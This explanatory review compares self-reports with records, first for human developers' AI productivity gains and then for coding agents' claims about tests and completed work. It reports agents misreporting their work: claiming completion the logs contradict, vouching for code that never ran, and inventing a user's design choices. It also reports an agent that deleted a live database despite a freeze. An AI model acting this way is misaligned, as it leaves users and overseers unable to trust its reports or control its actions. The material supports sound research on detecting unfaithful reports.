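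In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial that collected both statements and records from 16 programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks from these projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

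The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and could use AI on 136 of them. They mostly chose Cursor, an IDE with a built-in AI assistant, and models from the Claude family. No developer did the same task both ways, but random assignment made the two groups of tasks comparable. The researchers also adjusted for the remaining differences in difficulty, using the developers' forecasts of the time without AI. The effect is the change in average completion time:

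```
effect of AI = (time with AI allowed / time with AI forbidden) − 1
```

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After the trial they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had actually increased their time by 19 percent.

The forecast was therefore 43 percentage points too favourable and the recollection 39 points. With so few developers, the measured effect is uncertain. METR (2026), a report on a second trial, gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent for this slowdown. Even if the slowdown was only 2 percent, the recollection was 22 points too favourable.

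The Delft group asked for estimates only at registration. Becker and colleagues asked before and after the work, and the average estimate changed by only 4 points, so the developers learned very little about the tools' effect from doing it.

But to answer METR's final question, developers had to compare the time they remembered a task taking with AI to the time they imagined it would have taken without it. Estimating a test share requires no such comparison. The trial therefore shows that asking a second question does not necessarily correct the first answer, but it can't show that WatchDog's users would have repeated their mistake at the end of the recording.

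The developers entered a number on the final form, so a slider can't explain the overstatement either. A 2 meant that AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 meant twice as slow, and 1 meant no difference.

The developers were much better at judging individual tasks. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time. They consistently overstated the benefit, and also made ordinary random errors about single tasks.

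Outsiders were further off than the developers, with economists forecasting that AI would reduce completion time by 39 percent and machine-learning experts forecasting 38 percent. The developers may have started with a common expectation and kept it, much as some of WatchDog's users may have repeated the folklore about testing.

Another possibility is that the developers confused time with effort. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent continued to use Cursor. If easy work seems to take less time than it does, people will overestimate how much time a convenient tool saves. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers accepted slower work because it was easier, but their evidence was mixed.

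### Times noted after each task

The measured slowdown was itself based on self-reports. After each task, the developers wrote down how long they had actively worked on it. To check these entries, Becker and colleagues recalculated the slowdown from the lengths of the screen recordings. For the same tasks, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25 percent and the developers' entries gave 24 percent.

The final form asked the developers for their impression, which was that AI had saved time. This contradicted the times they had entered themselves, which were 34 percent longer on average for tasks with AI than for tasks without it, before any adjustment for difficulty. They could have discovered the discrepancy by averaging their own notes.

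For people who have to rely on self-reports, the most useful result is that a note made soon after a single piece of work can be good evidence even when its author's general impression is wrong.

The check does not prove that every entry was accurate, though. If all the developers had added a tenth to all their times, the slowdown would have been the same. For a detailed analysis, Becker and colleagues started with 128 recordings and removed 54 because the recording's length differed from the reported time by more than 20 percent, the recording was faulty, or the developer had used AI when it was forbidden. They do not say how many they removed for each reason.

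### What METR's follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers (interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by an estimated 4 percent for the new ones (interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase).

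METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

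The trial missed some of the people and tasks with the largest expected gains, so METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19 percent slowdown comes from experienced developers working on familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't measure the effect of current tools.

The follow-up neither overturns nor repeats the first trial's finding about self-reports. METR published no average of the developers' own estimates beside the new measurements, so the gap between estimated and measured savings is unknown for newer tools. If the returning developers still believed that AI saved them 20 percent of their time, and the measured 18 percent was right, their belief would have gone from badly wrong to nearly right even though they had become no better at observing themselves.

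Newer tools also made the records less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and then had trouble estimating how long the first task had taken. Others told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, including how many tests they chose to write. Two tasks with the same completion time may therefore have produced code with very different amounts of testing.

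Self-reported gains from AI have grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR had expected this difference, because people may use AI for quick jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that nobody needs.

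METR had no independent record of these respondents' productivity, but it looked closely at seven who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned caution from the 2025 trial, or they may be overcorrecting.

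METR also checked the survey responses for contradictory or impossible answers, and only about a third had none. The most common fault by far was a division of working time that added up to 150 percent or more, even on the lowest possible reading of the answers. WatchDog's slider ruled out this mistake.

### Changes that respondents rarely mentioned

People can also fail to notice that their work has changed. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from IDEs made by JetBrains, the company behind IntelliJ. The logs cover October 2022 to October 2024 and contain about 152 million events from 800 devices. Half of the devices belonged to people who used JetBrains's AI assistant every month from April 2024, and the other half to people who never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI tools.

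The table shows the answers beside the logs. The trends show how much an average device's monthly count changed from one month to the next.

| | Survey: effect of AI tools | Logs: AI users | Logs: non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity; characters typed | 82% up, 3% down | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality; debugger starts | 48% up, 10% down | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Editing own code; deletions | 44% up, 6% down, 50% no change | +102 | +7.6 |
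| Using outside code; pastes from outside the IDE | 37% up, 19% down, 44% no change | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching context; returns to the IDE window | 26% up, 21% down, 53% no change | +6.4 | −7.6 |

By the end of the period, the average AI user was typing about 13,500 more characters and making about 2,300 more deletions a month than at the start. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes developers' work in ways they often don't notice. They expect the same gap between self-reports and records with newer tools, because they attribute it to the limits of human self-assessment rather than to any particular technology.

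That is plausible, but the study does not establish it. The 62 respondents were not matched with the 800 devices, so nobody knows whether any one person's answer was wrong. The logs also span two years, whereas more than half of the respondents had used AI tools for a year or less, including four who had used them for less than a month.

The answers about editing also agree with the logs better than the contrast suggests, since most respondents who reported a change had its direction right. Half noticed no change, but 27 said they edited their code more and only 4 said less. On the use of outside code, 23 reported an increase and 12 a decrease.

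The clearest mismatch is in context switching. Respondents were almost evenly divided about which way it had changed, but in the logs it increased among AI users and decreased among the others. The increase was gradual, reaching about 147 more returns to the IDE window a month by the end of two years, or seven per working day, so even a reasonably observant developer could miss it.

The two columns also measure different things. A developer who types more has not necessarily become more productive, and one who starts the debugger less often may be writing better code or taking less care over it. People who adopted the assistant were also more active in the IDE from the outset. The logs show that AI users' habits changed, but not that the assistant caused the change, which is what survey respondents were asked about.

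Together with METR's trial, these results make testing look less like a special case. Developers overstated a benefit they expected from AI, and some may have missed gradual changes they had no reason to count. They did not exaggerate everything, and their notes on single tasks were fairly reliable. But only METR's trial compared the same people's statements and records closely enough to measure an error, and it had 16 participants.

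### Whether developers check AI-written code

In its 2025 trial, METR asked developers how they read AI-written code before submitting it, and also recorded them doing so. On the final form, 75 percent said they typically read every line of the AI-written code they used. The other options were skimming it or checking only that its output was correct. All the developers said they had to modify such code, and 56 percent said they often made major changes.

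The researchers also labelled developers' activity in the screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. In 44 recorded tasks with AI allowed, the developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The recordings in this analysis averaged 68 minutes, so 9 percent is roughly six minutes.

Six minutes is ample time to read every line of a 30-line change, but far too short for 600 lines. Becker and colleagues did not compare reading time with the amount of code for each task, so their figures can't be used to check what the developers said. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, according to data from Cursor. They were evidently willing to reject its work, but they could have rejected some of it at a glance.

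Other recorded figures vary widely. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent more than half of their time evaluating and editing AI output, several times the share in METR's trial. They also cite Sahoo and colleagues, who found that developers later deleted 18 percent of the AI-suggested code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7 percent. Developers therefore sometimes keep checking a suggestion after accepting it, and a count of accepted suggestions is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read them.

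One developer interviewed by Sergeyuk and colleagues said he was "more paranoid" about AI-written code and triple-checked it. His claim cannot be checked against the logs, because the researchers did not link them to the interviewees. METR asked respondents to its 2026 survey how they reviewed AI tools' work but has not yet analysed their answers.

A researcher checking a claim such as "I read every line" would need to know which lines the AI wrote, how long each was on the screen and whether the developer changed it before submitting. Even then, the record would show only that the code had been in front of the developer. It is much easier to check whether a developer ran the tests, because a test run leaves a result.

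## What coding agents ran and reported in controlled tests

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, the harness, that runs the model's commands. Suppose a user asks an agent to make `priceWithTax` apply a reduced rate to books. The model writes a command to search the project for the function. The harness runs it and adds the output to the model's next input. The model then writes an edit, the harness saves it, and the loop continues until the model stops issuing commands and writes a final message, such as "Books now use the reduced rate. All 12 tests pass."

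Every command a coding agent runs goes through the harness, which can log it with its output. Researchers can then check each claim in the agent's final message against the log. WatchDog could miss tests that developers ran in a separate window, but an agent normally can't run tests outside the harness.

An agent reports on one task it has just finished, whereas WatchDog's users estimated their time over a whole project. The commands and results are usually still in the model's input when it writes the report, so forgetting is less likely to explain a false report.

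### What an execution record contains

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) includes the record of an agent that worked on the tests of a project called geometer. The agent ran the same test command four times:

| Test run | Failed | Passed | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 77 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 90 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 93 | 0 |

A program returns an exit code when it ends, and 0 conventionally means success. The record would support a report from this agent that all 93 tests passed, as long as the agent changed nothing after the fourth run. It would not support a claim that the tests covered most of the code, because the agent never tried to measure coverage. Across all 675 runs in the study, agents made no attempt to measure coverage in 376 and tried in 211.

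### How often agents ran tests

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents programming tasks in small web applications he had built. He mainly wanted to know whether a rules file, a page of standing instructions stored with the code, controls what an agent does. The agents worked with his rules file, a neutral file of the same length, or neither. Each task had three steps, and the agent ended each step with a message, which gave Dhuri 504 messages to compare with the records.

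| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenCode with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 180 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| Ran the test suite before the final message | 180 | 108 | – | – |
| Said that the tests passed | 161 | 106 | 80 | 93 |
| Said that the task was complete | 18 | 74 | 52 | 65 |
| Said so while most hidden tests failed | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite in all 288 of their steps. The dashes mean Dhuri has no count for the other two agents, because Gemini CLI's output gave the number of commands but not the commands, and his program did not read the part of OpenCode's output that contained the commands.

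Developers in the 2019 IDE study ran a test in only 8 percent of the sessions when they could have run one. The two figures measure different things, because a step in Dhuri's study is a complete task, while an IDE session may be ten minutes of reading. His tasks also asked for new tests, which is a strong hint to run them. Even so, these two agents clearly ran tests routinely as part of finishing a task.

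Dhuri counted 267 messages in which Claude Code or Codex CLI said that the tests passed, and the agents had run the suite before every one. The count doesn't show whether they ran it again after their last edit. Dhuri also looked for messages in which an agent said the tests passed while the application's original tests failed, and found none.

The last row of the table covers a different claim, that the task was complete. Dhuri wrote tests from the task descriptions and stored them where the agents could not read them. He counted a message as an over-claim if it called the task complete while fewer than half of these tests passed. Of the 209 claims of completion, 11 were over-claims, all by Codex CLI with the rules file. He confirmed two more in a separate set of tasks, for a total of 13.

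In the 11 cases, Codex CLI's own tests had passed. Under the rules file, agents had to protect requests that might arrive twice by requiring a special key with each one. Codex CLI applied this rule to requests that the task had not mentioned, and wrote tests that supplied the key. The hidden tests did not supply it, so the application rejected their requests. Dhuri calls the agent's reading of the rule defensible. Codex CLI was right that its tests had passed, but whether it was also right that the task was complete depended on whose reading of the task was correct.

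The 11 over-claims were not all independent mistakes. They came from four three-step tasks, and in each task the agent added the requirement in the first step and carried it into the next two. The one other step in those tasks also failed most of the hidden tests, but the agent reported only that the tests passed, so it did not count as an over-claim. Claude Code rarely wrote that a task was complete, so it had few chances to over-claim by this definition.

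In one of the two additional cases, Codex CLI reported that it had implemented both functions but that its tests failed because a package was missing. In the other, all three hidden tests failed, although OpenCode had reported that its single test passed.

### What the agents' own tests caught

A test can't catch a mistake that its author repeats in the test. Suppose the agent that changed `priceWithTax` wrongly assumes the reduced rate for books also applies to magazines. If it then writes a test that checks for the reduced rate on a magazine, the test passes, and the agent can truthfully report that it passed.

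*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a feature over several stages, gives figures on how well agents' own tests predict the results of hidden tests. The last run of the agent's own tests passed in 73.8 percent of stages. In those stages, the code passed the hidden tests 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent across all stages. When the last run had failed, the code passed the hidden tests 45.2 percent of the time.

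Differences in difficulty could distort this comparison, so the researchers also looked at 161 groups of runs in which agents had worked on the same stage of the same task with different results. In these groups, code passed the hidden tests 52.9 percent of the time if the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9 percent if they had failed, a difference of only 5 points.

Agents whose tests addressed every requirement in the task got 54.9 percent of the work right, compared with 42.1 percent for agents whose tests addressed only some.

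Running tests for the relevant part of a project helps somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines the first passing test in each of 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. In about half of the runs, the agent had tested the part of the project that the hidden tests also covered, and its code was correct 72 percent of the time. When it had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, its code was correct 60 percent of the time. When faulty code passed the agent's own tests, further work seldom fixed it. Only 2 to 6 percent of runs, depending on the set of tasks, went from such a false pass to correct code.

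Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied agents that keep building on their own work. They took 280 sequences of 20 changes from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects and had ten agents make the changes in order. After each change, the researchers ran hidden tests without telling the agent the results. The agents completed 95 percent of the changes when given them one at a time, but when they had to make all 20 in a row, the project worked at the end in only 51 percent of attempts.

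Most of the difference came from undetected mistakes. The agents typically submitted a change once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance that the change was wrong. When it was wrong, the next request was about twice as likely to fail. When told only that verification had failed, the agents fixed 28 to 60 percent of the newly failing tests, depending on the model, compared with 8 to 30 percent without that message.

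Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests come from the projects' real developers, but language models wrote the descriptions the agents worked from, and no human has reviewed those descriptions. Some of the agents' apparent mistakes may therefore result from gaps in the descriptions. The researchers tried to prevent this by having models from three families compare each description with its tests.

All of these results concern how well a passing test predicts correct code. They don't show whether writing tests improves the code. An agent may use its tests to find and fix five mistakes before the final run passes, and a comparison of final runs does not show those fixes.

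*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the benefit directly. Its benchmark has coding agents build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In one experiment, the researchers told some of the coding agents to invent at least six varied test cases, write down the expected results and run their product on them. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 out of 100 for PDF translation and from 29.6 to 31.2 for producing presentations. Each condition had three attempts, and neither increase is larger than the ordinary variation between attempts.

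Test cases from outside made much more difference. In a similar experiment on the same two tasks, agents that received two examples with scores and feedback scored about 30 points higher than agents that received none. Adding two more examples did not improve the results. The increases in the two experiments are not exactly comparable because the sets of hidden cases differed slightly. Outside examples could reveal a misunderstanding that an agent's own cases might repeat.

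*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the same problem in business software. When an agent misspells a field name, the program produces an error and the agent corrects it, but breaking a company policy produces no error. One agent assumed without evidence that damaged LED boards belonged in a fridge and wrote working code based on that assumption. The agents almost always reported success, whether the result was right or wrong, although the study gives no count.

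### Reports that the records contradict

Wang and colleagues compared coding agents' final reports with the logs, the finished files and the feedback the agents had received, looking for reports that misdescribed the work. An agent that misreads a task can still report accurately what it ran. The researchers did not count a later failure on hidden cases against a report. If an agent wrote that its product worked on the two example cases, and it did, they counted the claim as accurate, however badly the product performed on other cases.

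| | Built a new agent | Improved an existing agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of these, contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports that admitted partial work or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of these, contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models claimed completion in 40 reports, and the records contradicted 9 of them (22.5 percent). They admitted a shortfall in 21 reports, and the records contradicted none of those. If contradictions were equally likely in both groups, all nine would fall among the 40 about one time in 60. That calculation treats the reports as independent, but they are not, because the same five models wrote them.

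An admission of failure was a good sign that the rest of the report was accurate. This is partly because an author who writes "the export does not work yet" makes fewer claims that could be found false by checking a record than one who writes that everything works. Even an unreliable author would therefore be caught less often in modest reports. Readers can still use the admission as a sign of accuracy.

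In four of the six contradicted reports from new agents, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program for repairing software produced the required output for both example cases. The file it delivered differed from every version it had run, so the agent had no result to support the statement, though the program may have worked. A developer makes the same mistake by running the tests, making one more edit and then writing "tests pass".

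The other two reports contradicted feedback the agents had already received. Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as complete and validated, and said all citations resolved. One round earlier, both example cases had scored 5 out of 100, and the evaluation had found no matching citations.

Some reports were wrong about which version the agent had delivered. GPT-5.5 made several attempts to improve an agent that operates a desktop computer, and the benchmark automatically selected the third attempt because it had scored best. GPT-5.5's final report described safeguards that existed only in the fourth. GPT-5.5 had built those safeguards, but a user who relied on the report would wrongly expect the delivered program to have them.

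The agents in this study faced unusually hard tasks. The products they built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and 20 of the 50 scored zero. An agent that fails often has more chances to falsely claim success, so 22.5 percent is not an estimate for ordinary programming tasks. AI tools helped label the reports, and the researchers then reviewed the labels.

The plainest false claim an agent can make is that tests pass when it has run none, but such claims are harder to count than one might expect. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, looked for them in three commercial agents and 11 models in the OpenCode harness. Each of these 14 configurations went through six staged scenarios three times, for 18 runs per configuration and 252 in all. A program compared every final message with the log of commands.

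Parikh counted three kinds of problem together: claiming that tests passed without running any, executing a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while saying almost nothing. He found such problems in five of Gemini CLI's 18 runs and two of Claude Code's, and none in most configurations. Because the count doesn't separate the three kinds, Gemini CLI's five runs may include five false claims about tests or none. His figures establish only that most configurations had no such claims in these scenarios.

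Dhuri cites an experiment by Yang, He and Zhou on whether agents follow open-source projects' rules for AI contributions. Some of the agents wrote "all tests pass" without having run a corresponding check.

### What staged tasks leave out

Dhuri's applications each had about 60 to 120 lines in their main file and 5 to 12 hidden tests. An agent can run a suite that small almost instantly, while some projects at Worldline, the payments company, needed hours to run their tests. Dhuri's perfect record of 288 test runs therefore cannot show what an agent does when it has to choose between a long wait and an incomplete check.

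Even on small tasks, a perfect record does not rule out rare failures. An agent that skipped the tests in 1 percent of its tasks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 288 tasks without skipping them. For the 21 modest reports in AgentSWE, a failure rate of about 13 percent would give the same chance of a perfect record. Both calculations assume independent cases, and the real uncertainty is greater because the data come from a handful of agents.

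The staging also affects how often problems appear. To see how agents react, Parikh designed his scenarios around a shortcut that makes a job look finished or a user who insists on something untrue. The results are useful for comparing agents in the same situations, but they don't show how often those situations come up in ordinary programming.

Dhuri turned off these products' permission prompts, and every agent worked alone until it had finished. In ordinary use, a person might interrupt, refuse a command or ask whether the agent really ran the tests. Any of these could make the agent's report more accurate, or lead the agent to tell an impatient user that everything is fine. None of these experiments measured these effects.

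### Forecasts of success

The closest parallel to the estimates on WatchDog's slider is in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real projects. Three models each estimated the probability that an agent running on the same model would succeed.

The forecaster was a separate copy of the agent doing the work. The researchers let it read the project's files but not run code, so that it would not see test results. Before the work, it had only the task and the project. During the work, it also had the agent's steps so far, and afterwards it had the finished change. In a variant of this last condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

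The table shows the average forecasts beside the actual success rates. Some are calculated from the published differences between the two.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
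| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After the work, the models' estimates of the probability of success were 34 to 55 points too high. The gap between estimated and measured values for WatchDog's Eclipse users was 14 to 17 points, but those values were shares of working time, a very different quantity. As in METR's trial, asking again after the work did little to correct the first estimate, and two of the three models gave almost the same answer as before.

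The forecasts fell during the work by about the same amount for agents that later succeeded as for those that failed, so the drop does not show that the models had noticed trouble. Claude Opus 4.5's late forecast of 17 percent was too low, and the model was not much better at identifying the failures.

Kaddour and colleagues separately measured how well each model's forecasts distinguished its successful changes from its failed ones. For a random pair of one successful and one failed change, GPT-5.2 Codex gave the successful one a higher probability after the work 58 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 55 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 51 percent. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these figures is clearly different from the 50 percent expected from guessing. METR's developers were better at telling their tasks apart.

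Telling the forecaster to look for bugs brought the average forecasts closer to the truth. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad changes, so a user could get the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast. The other two models lowered their forecasts more for bad changes, but not by enough to rule out chance.

In one example, a change meant to make a library catalogue return an additional identifier failed. The ordinary forecaster had given it an 85 percent chance of success because the addition looked small and sensible. The forecaster looking for bugs had given it 25 percent because it followed the data further and found that a later function would leave the identifier out.

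In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each overestimated the success of both models' changes, so a preference for their own work does not alone explain the high ratings. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT's changes higher than its own.

How overconfident a model appears also depends on how hard the tasks are. These agents failed at most of what they attempted, so any forecaster that usually expects success would look badly overconfident. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 95 percent of their requests one at a time, so a forecast of 73 percent would have been too low for them.

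Cuadron and Gupta avoided this problem by having the same ten models review equal numbers of correct and faulty changes. For each faulty change, they included a correct version by the same model. The reviewers were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the faulty changes. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Not all current models are overconfident, then, but even the strict reviewers could barely tell working code from broken code.

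## What coding agents in everyday use have reported about testing

Staged tasks show how agents can misreport their work. To learn how often developers encounter such misreports, researchers need records of agents working on real projects, such as SWE-chat, a public collection of nearly 6,000 sessions from early 2026. Developers agreed to share the logs, which contain their messages, the agent's replies and the commands the agent ran.

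*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) searched these sessions for false or unsupported claims that agents made about their own work. In one session, a developer complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after that, and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

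### How the researchers found false reports

Yang and colleagues built on *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That study used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The search found 16,118 such episodes, and in 23 percent of them the agent had misreported the state of its work. Two experts read 200 of the episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

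Yang and colleagues took 1,221 annotations of misreporting from that study and went back to the conversations. They kept only the 395 claims that the developer had challenged and the agent had then conceded were wrong or unsupported. They also checked each claim against the record, and in 339 cases they could establish what was wrong. In the other 56, the record did not show what state the work had been in.

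The researchers sorted the 339 claims into four categories. Some of the examples below involve a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project that other developers can review before merging.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | The agent's code passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
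| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | The agent said that a program prints no closing message in a trial run, but the developer had a trial run that printed it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | The agent said that its fix was already in a pull request, but reviewers had merged that request an hour before the fix existed |

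The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to more than one category.

In most of these cases the agent had done real work. In the largest group of overstated successes, with 110 claims, agents reported that a job was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71 claims, they promised that the code would work under a condition it did not handle. One agent had to restore the indexes of several kinds of database table. After two tests passed, it reported that all tasks were complete, but the code skipped one kind of table, which the tests had not covered.

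Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long repairs account for much of the average.

### Three ways a claim about tests can fail

An author who wrongly says the tests passed may have run no tests, misreported the result, or tested an earlier version of the code. Yang and colleagues do not say how many of the 339 claims concerned testing, but some of their smaller groups roughly match these failures.

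Thirteen of the disputed claims (3.8 percent) misstated whether or when the agent had done something. Invented test runs would fall into this category along with any other invented action, so they were probably rare. In the published example, an agent said it had added tooltips in seven places, but for one of them, a button, it had only prepared the code.

Twenty-one claims (6.2 percent) misreported the result of a check. One agent ran Biome, a program that looks for faults in code without running it, and kept only the output lines that contained the word "Checked". The remaining line showed the number of files checked and that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print that line even when it has found faults, and a later check found one.

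In twelve claims (3.5 percent), agents credited work or results to the wrong version. For instance, one agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had run, but on the old version, and the new one had not started yet.

These groups contain at most 46 claims, or 14 percent of the total, and many had nothing to do with tests. In a larger group of 56 claims (16.5 percent), agents cited a real edit or check as proof of something it did not establish. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to extend. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the developer that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the developer tried it immediately afterward.

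The equivalent mistake with `priceWithTax` would be for an agent to test only that function and then report that the web shop's checkout shows the right total. The log would confirm that the test passed, so a reader who looked only for a successful test run would not notice that the agent hadn't tested the checkout.

### Claims that nobody disputed

The shares above cover only mistakes that a developer noticed and an agent conceded, so they leave out false reports that everyone believed, reports that the agent went on defending, and problems that the developer fixed without comment. Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. A developer sees within seconds that a plugin hangs, but someone who reads that all the tests passed has little reason to run them again. False claims about tests may therefore be more common than their share of the disputes suggests.

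To find undisputed cases, Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports about work. One researcher compared the claims with the record and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 percent). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

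The 37 percent includes reports whose only error is a wrong file count, and Yang and colleagues do not break the figure down by type, so it cannot be read as a rate of false statements about tests. They present it as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all agents. Tang and colleagues report that Claude models wrote about 95 percent of the SWE-chat responses they annotated, so the result is weak evidence about agents that run on other companies' models.

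In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce applied a stricter standard to 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own work. It counted a session as "overselling" if the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supported, and if the accurate picture was available to the agent. It classed a case as severe if the agent misled the user blatantly and persistently, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live.

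Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions. In one, an agent was told to interview a developer about design choices, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time and saved the list as the developer's decisions. In another case, which Transluce considered borderline overselling rather than severe, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the link was on a page behind a login the agent could not get past.

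The 37 and 1.8 percent figures are compatible because most unsupported claims do not cause serious damage. Transluce also designed its procedure to avoid false accusations. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued the opposite case whenever the verdict was severe. This makes the 1.8 percent figure more likely to be too low than too high.

Tang and colleagues report that misreporting made up a growing share of disputes between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of disputes per user message fell over the same period, so the growing share does not show that agents misreported more often. The rise was not statistically significant within IDE sessions or command-line sessions alone. The growing number of command-line sessions may explain part of the trend, because misreporting is more common in disputes there (27 percent) than in the IDE (20 percent).

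### When the concession is wrong

An agent's admission of a mistake is another statement about its own work, and it can be as unreliable as the original claim. The agent may admit a mistake because the record shows one or simply because the user is unhappy. In the 56 claims that Yang and colleagues could not resolve, the agent admitted a mistake that the surviving record neither confirms nor rules out.

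In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it daily. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his complaint of 17 July that the agent had produced fake data and fake reports and was "lying about our unit test". The agent later deleted the project's live database, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes.

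When he questioned the agent, it said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). It also said he could not restore the data, but he did. The agent had therefore reported the deletion accurately but overstated the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which may explain its mistake about recovery.

Both press accounts rely mainly on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Neither includes an execution record for the unit test, so it is unclear whether the agent skipped it, misreported its result or ran it on other code. Masad's acknowledgement supports the claim that the database was deleted, but not the complaint about the test.

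### How well an automatic check works

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, to find false claims before a developer relies on them. It uses a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to split a report into separate claims and compare each one with the record up to that point, excluding any later complaint or concession. The model's instructions describe what to look for, based on the categories from the disputed cases.

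The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports in their random sample. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and records and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims found (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| False or unsupported claims missed | 63 | 195 |
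| Sound claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |

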